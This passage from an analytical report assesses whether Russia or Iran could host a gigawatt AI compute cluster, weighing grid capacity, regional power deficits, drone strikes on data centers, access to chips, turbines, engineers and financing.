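| Deputy energy minister, September 2026 | about 5 GW | – |
| System Operator (runs the grid), with mining | 4.2 GW | up to 15.3 GW in five years |
| Deputy energy minister, "useful" data centers only | 1.7 GW | – |
| Cabinet | about 1 GW (implied) | 2.5 GW by 2030 |
| NF Group, a property consultancy | 1.8 GW | 3 to 3.5 GW in five years |

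The first two rows come from TASS's *Grid-connected data center capacity in Russia reaches 5 GW* and the next two from its *Capacity of network-connected miners, data centers in Russia up by one third*. NF Group's figures are in ServerNews' *NF Group*.

The System Operator's 15.3 GW forecast is six times the cabinet's. It probably includes mining and projects that have requested a connection but will never be built, so the lower forecasts are more believable. Under the lower forecasts, a gigawatt cluster would take most of the growth Russia expects across all its data centers.

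### Where Russia has power to spare

A one-gigawatt customer would add less than 1 percent to peak demand on the main Russian grid, which is around 160 GW. The System Operator expects the peak to reach 190 GW in 2032, with about 270 GW of plants connected to the main system, according to RusCable.ru's *Системный оператор разработал проект СиПР ЭЭС России на 2027–2032 годы* (2026). After a 15 percent reserve, Russia will have about 10 GW to spare if 85 percent of that capacity counts as firm, but will be about 3 GW short if only 80 percent does. The balance differs greatly between regions.

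| Region | Power balance |
|---|---|
| Moscow and surroundings | Deficit of 1.6 GW expected in 2030 and 4.2 GW in 2042 |
| Siberia as a whole | Planned deficit of 5.4 TWh a year, or 15.2 TWh in a dry year |
| Southeast Siberia | Short of power, with 2.4 GW of new plants due within six years |
| Far East | Record peak of 8.3 GW on a system with about 11 GW of plants |
| Northwest and Middle Volga | Some surplus that customers can use without new plants |

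Moscow and its suburbs hold about three quarters of Russia's commercial data center capacity, and new connections there are almost impossible to get, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026).

Siberia's electricity balance depends on how much water is available for hydropower. The official plan for 2026 to 2031, quoted in Interfax's *Для покрытия энергодефицита в Сибири предложено использовать ВИЭ*, projects a deficit of about 1 TWh in an average year and 10.9 TWh in a dry one, even if developers build no new data centers. Closing the existing data centers as well would eliminate the deficit in an average year but not in a dry one. A gigawatt cluster running constantly would add 8.76 TWh a year to the projected deficits.

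The Stolypin Institute, a Russian research group that promotes Siberian data centers, reaches the opposite conclusion from older data. Its study, described in ProKazan's *Энергосистема Сибири способна обеспечить сеть дата-центров мощностью до 200 МВт*, puts Siberia's surplus at 13.6 TWh in 2024, one and a half times what a cluster uses. Both figures can be right, because demand has grown since 2024 and the official plan covers later years, when demand will be higher.

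The mining ban has released less power than Aris suggests. Siberian data centers, a category that includes legal miners, used 3.6 TWh less in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Prime's *Энергопотребление дата-центров в Сибири упало на 3,6 миллиардов кВтч* (2026). That is an average of about 410 MW. The figure would miss any illegal miners that also shut down. But the government banned mining in southeast Siberia because the area was short of power, so the 410 MW went towards reducing that shortage and isn't available to a new customer.

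Russia's long-term plan would help by adding 16.8 GW of new power plants in Siberia by 2042, or about a gigawatt a year. The region added only 8 GW over the past 30 years (RusCable.ru), so construction would have to go about four times as fast. Fyodor Opadchy, the head of the System Operator, says Siberia will have spare power only if the planned plants are built, according to Prime.

The Far East looks worse. Its grid operates largely separately from the rest of Russia's, and demand is growing about twice as fast as the national average (RusCable.ru's *Фёдор Опадчий на ВЭФ-2026* (2026)). If the grid's lowest load is half its peak, losing a gigawatt cluster would change the frequency by roughly 1.5 Hz per second, above the limit of 1 Hz per second.

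That leaves the Northwest and the Middle Volga. The Northwest has surplus power partly because Russia stopped selling electricity to Finland in 2022 and the Baltic states disconnected from its grid in 2025. BRICS Magazine's *Hunger Games for Energy* (2026) quotes an engineer saying that developers can connect hundreds of megawatts in the Leningrad, Tver, Smolensk and Tomsk regions. A gigawatt at one site would still need new power lines, and probably new plants.

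### Where the Chinese customers come from

Aris writes that China "has already signed up to be a customer", but the same article later says only that Alibaba and Tencent are reported to be exploring Russian cloud services. *Russia can earn billions from data center services exports* (www1.ru, 2026), published a day earlier, cites the Russian newspaper Izvestia and says the two companies "can" cut their costs by placing computing in Russia. The claim thus grew from possible savings to a signed customer, and neither article names a contract.

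Aris also cites unnamed reports that Chinese carmakers in Russia have increased their spending on Russian cloud services thirteenfold. This doesn't show that Russia exports computing to China. Russian law requires companies to keep their Russian customers' data inside the country, so a Chinese carmaker has to buy Russian cloud services to sell cars there.

Chinese technology companies rent about 4 GW of data centers abroad, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*. The article lists foreign sites for ByteDance, the biggest user of data centers in China, in Malaysia, Norway, Finland, the United States and other countries, but none in Russia. China has over 24 GW of data centers at home and another 20 GW under way.

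Demand mostly flows out of Russia. Russian companies are increasingly buying access to Chinese AI models, which are cheap and easier to pay for under sanctions than American ones, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Some Russian data center operators are also looking for capacity in Central Asia, including AI chips, according to iXBT's *Российские компании попросили разрешить им использовать зарубежные дата-центры* (2026).

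### Drone strikes on Russian data centers

Russian operators began looking abroad after Ukrainian drones hit five data centers in October 2026. The first three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, which lost about 115 MW, according to Kommersant's *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров*. Yandex had restored its main services by the end of the month and opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months (Vedomosti, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы*, 2026).

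AI hardware may take much longer to recover. *Украинские удары отбросили развитие ИИ в России на годы назад*, published by the Ukrainian outlet ua.news, cites an investigation by the Russian-language site T-invariant, which found that the strikes disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers. The sites cooled their servers by blowing outdoor air through them, so soot from the fires got into the racks and caused short circuits. Ukraine has an interest in exaggerating the damage, but the mechanism is plausible. A sealed liquid loop with dry coolers would keep the soot away from the chips but sacrifice some of the free cooling that makes Siberia attractive.

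The Northwest is also within range, since one of the October drones hit a data center in the Leningrad region. Siberia is much safer because it is farther from Ukraine, though in June 2025 Ukraine struck an air base near Irkutsk with drones launched from trucks inside Russia. Russia's safest sites are therefore in the regions that lack power.

### Chips

Neither country can make AI chips. Russian designers had their best processors made in Taiwan until 2022, and Russian factories can produce only chips about two decades behind the leading edge. Iran has no factory close to that level. The Insider reports that even the servers on the Russian government's lists of domestic products contain foreign parts.

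Published estimates of diverted chips, meaning chips that reach a country despite export controls, fall far short of what a gigawatt cluster needs. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 1,100 AI servers had reached Russia in five months. At eight chips each, that is around 9,000 chips, or 2 percent of the 430,000 in a gigawatt cluster, and at that pace Russia would need about twenty years to fill one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that China received between 10,000 and several hundred thousand diverted chips in 2024. Even at its middle estimate of 140,000 a year, filling one cluster would take about three years.

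Russia's total server imports put an upper limit on its AI chip imports. The Insider cites a figure of 35,000 servers for 2024, most of them ordinary machines without AI chips. Even if every server had carried eight AI chips, the total would have been 280,000.

Yandex's three supercomputers together held fewer than 4,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, a model first sold in 2020. Cloud.ru, one of Russia's main cloud companies, leases 56 MW of data center capacity and is testing Russian and Chinese servers for its next site, according to www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026).

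### Whether China could spare the chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the Chinese chip with the best public figures. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a system of 384 of them draws about 559 kW and performs about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. One chip is therefore a little under a third as fast as an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which performs about 2.5 petaflops.

*chips that fit: 833 MW ÷ 559 kW × 384 ≈ 570,000*

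*chips to match 430,000 Blackwells: 430,000 × 2.5 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.4 million, drawing about 2 GW*

A gigawatt site full of these chips would do about 40 percent as much computing as one full of NVIDIA's GB300s, so a host would need more than twice the power to match it. This is a particular problem for Iran, which has no spare electricity to make up for less efficient chips. Huawei's newer chips will probably narrow the gap.

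Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A gigawatt cluster would need about 570,000. China could supply them over three years by giving up about a third of that output each year, but its own developers already want more chips than they can get. China would therefore have to prioritize the foreign cluster over a domestic one of the same size.

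### Turbines and foreign service

Both countries do better on power equipment. The Russian company Power Machines makes a 170 MW gas turbine derived from a Siemens design, and the state group Rostec makes a 110 MW one. A gigawatt site would need about eight of the 170 MW turbines, including spares. Russia plans to add about 7.4 GW of gas plants between 2027 and 2032, or 1.2 GW a year, so the cluster would use roughly a year's worth of the planned additions.

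Western companies supplied many of the efficient gas plants that Russia built before the war, but stopped servicing them after 2022. Russian firms now repair the plants with parts they make or import, so a cluster developer would have to assume a larger discount for breakdowns than the 22 percent PJM uses.

Iran has had longer to adapt to sanctions. The Iranian company MAPNA builds and maintains turbines of about 160 MW, also derived from a Siemens design. Iran Daily reports that, according to officials, workers recently installed a gas unit at the Neka power plant in 99 days with locally made equipment, instead of the usual four months or more. In summer heat and thin air, each turbine might produce about 130 MW, so a cluster would need ten or eleven, including spares. Iran could probably build that many within five years, but it would have to choose not to use them to ease its own power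 shortage and find enough gas to run them.

Solar panels and batteries would avoid the gas problem. A project like the one in Abu Dhabi needs 5.2 GW of panels, which Chinese factories export in little more than a week. But Iran added only about 1 GW of the 5 to 7 GW of solar and wind power it planned for 2025, according to Khatinoglu.

### Lost specialists and tight budgets

Russia once had the engineers to run a large cluster. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists for the country falling further behind in AI. His best example is Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by Yandex's founder, which has a multibillion-dollar contract to sell AI computing to Microsoft. Many of the people who knew how to build such sites in Russia now build them for American customers. Kiselev adds that Iran's technology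 companies boomed in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them and many entrepreneurs gave up.

Fewer new engineers are also entering the industry. The head of a Russian data center association says universities graduate very few of the electrical, ventilation and cooling engineers it needs (RB.ru's *Ввод новых мощностей для ЦОДов в России сократился в 8 раз*).

Money is another obstacle. TechCentral.ie reports that Russian developers suspended 38 data center projects over three years and had 42 under construction in mid-2026, with a total cost of €3.3 billion. The 128 projects in planning would together cost €11.7 billion, less than half the price of one gigawatt cluster. With the central bank's interest rate at 14.25 percent, few private companies can borrow for a site that takes ten years to pay for itself.

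The most ambitious plan for Siberia is also far below a gigawatt. The Stolypin Institute's *Развитие инфраструктуры данных в Восточной Сибири* (2026) proposes a 200 MW site near Irkutsk that would be the largest in Russia. It calls sites of 150 to 200 MW comparable to the largest in the world, a comparison that is years out of date. According to ProKazan, the site's racks would take up to 40 kW each, while a GB300 rack needs up to 140 kW. The project is a conventional data center and couldn't train a frontier model without a redesign.

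### Both countries on both tests

With Chinese help, Russia could build a gigawatt-scale cluster in about five years. It has the fuel, the grid, the transformer makers and a turbine industry, and it could start with a few hundred megawatts in the Northwest or on the Volga while it built new power plants. Either the Russian state or China would have to pay. If China refused to supply the chips, Russia could host the cluster only in theory, because nobody else would sell it several hundred thousand chips and it couldn't make them itself within five years.

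With Chinese help, Iran could also host a cluster after about five years, but only if the strikes stopped and the government reserved a gigawatt of new supply for the cluster while its citizens lived with blackouts. The war makes an end to the strikes doubtful, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock* reported in late November that another strike was possible in January. Without China, Iran is a notional host for the same reason as Russia, and it would also be short of power.

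A Chinese decision to supply the chips would therefore be more likely to change Russia's grade than Iran's. China could easily deliver them to Russia across their long land border. Iran is under an American naval blockade, so racks would have to come by air or by rail through Central Asia. Chinese banks and manufacturers that dealt with either country would risk American sanctions, though this risk matters less to Huawei, which is already sanctioned.

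China would normally gain little from putting a cluster in Russia. It generates nearly nine times as much electricity as Russia and can connect a gigawatt at home faster than Russia could. That could change if an international agreement limited clusters in China and Beijing wanted one elsewhere. The chips would still have to come from Chinese factories, so inspectors who could count Huawei's output would have a good chance of noticing that more than half a million were missing.
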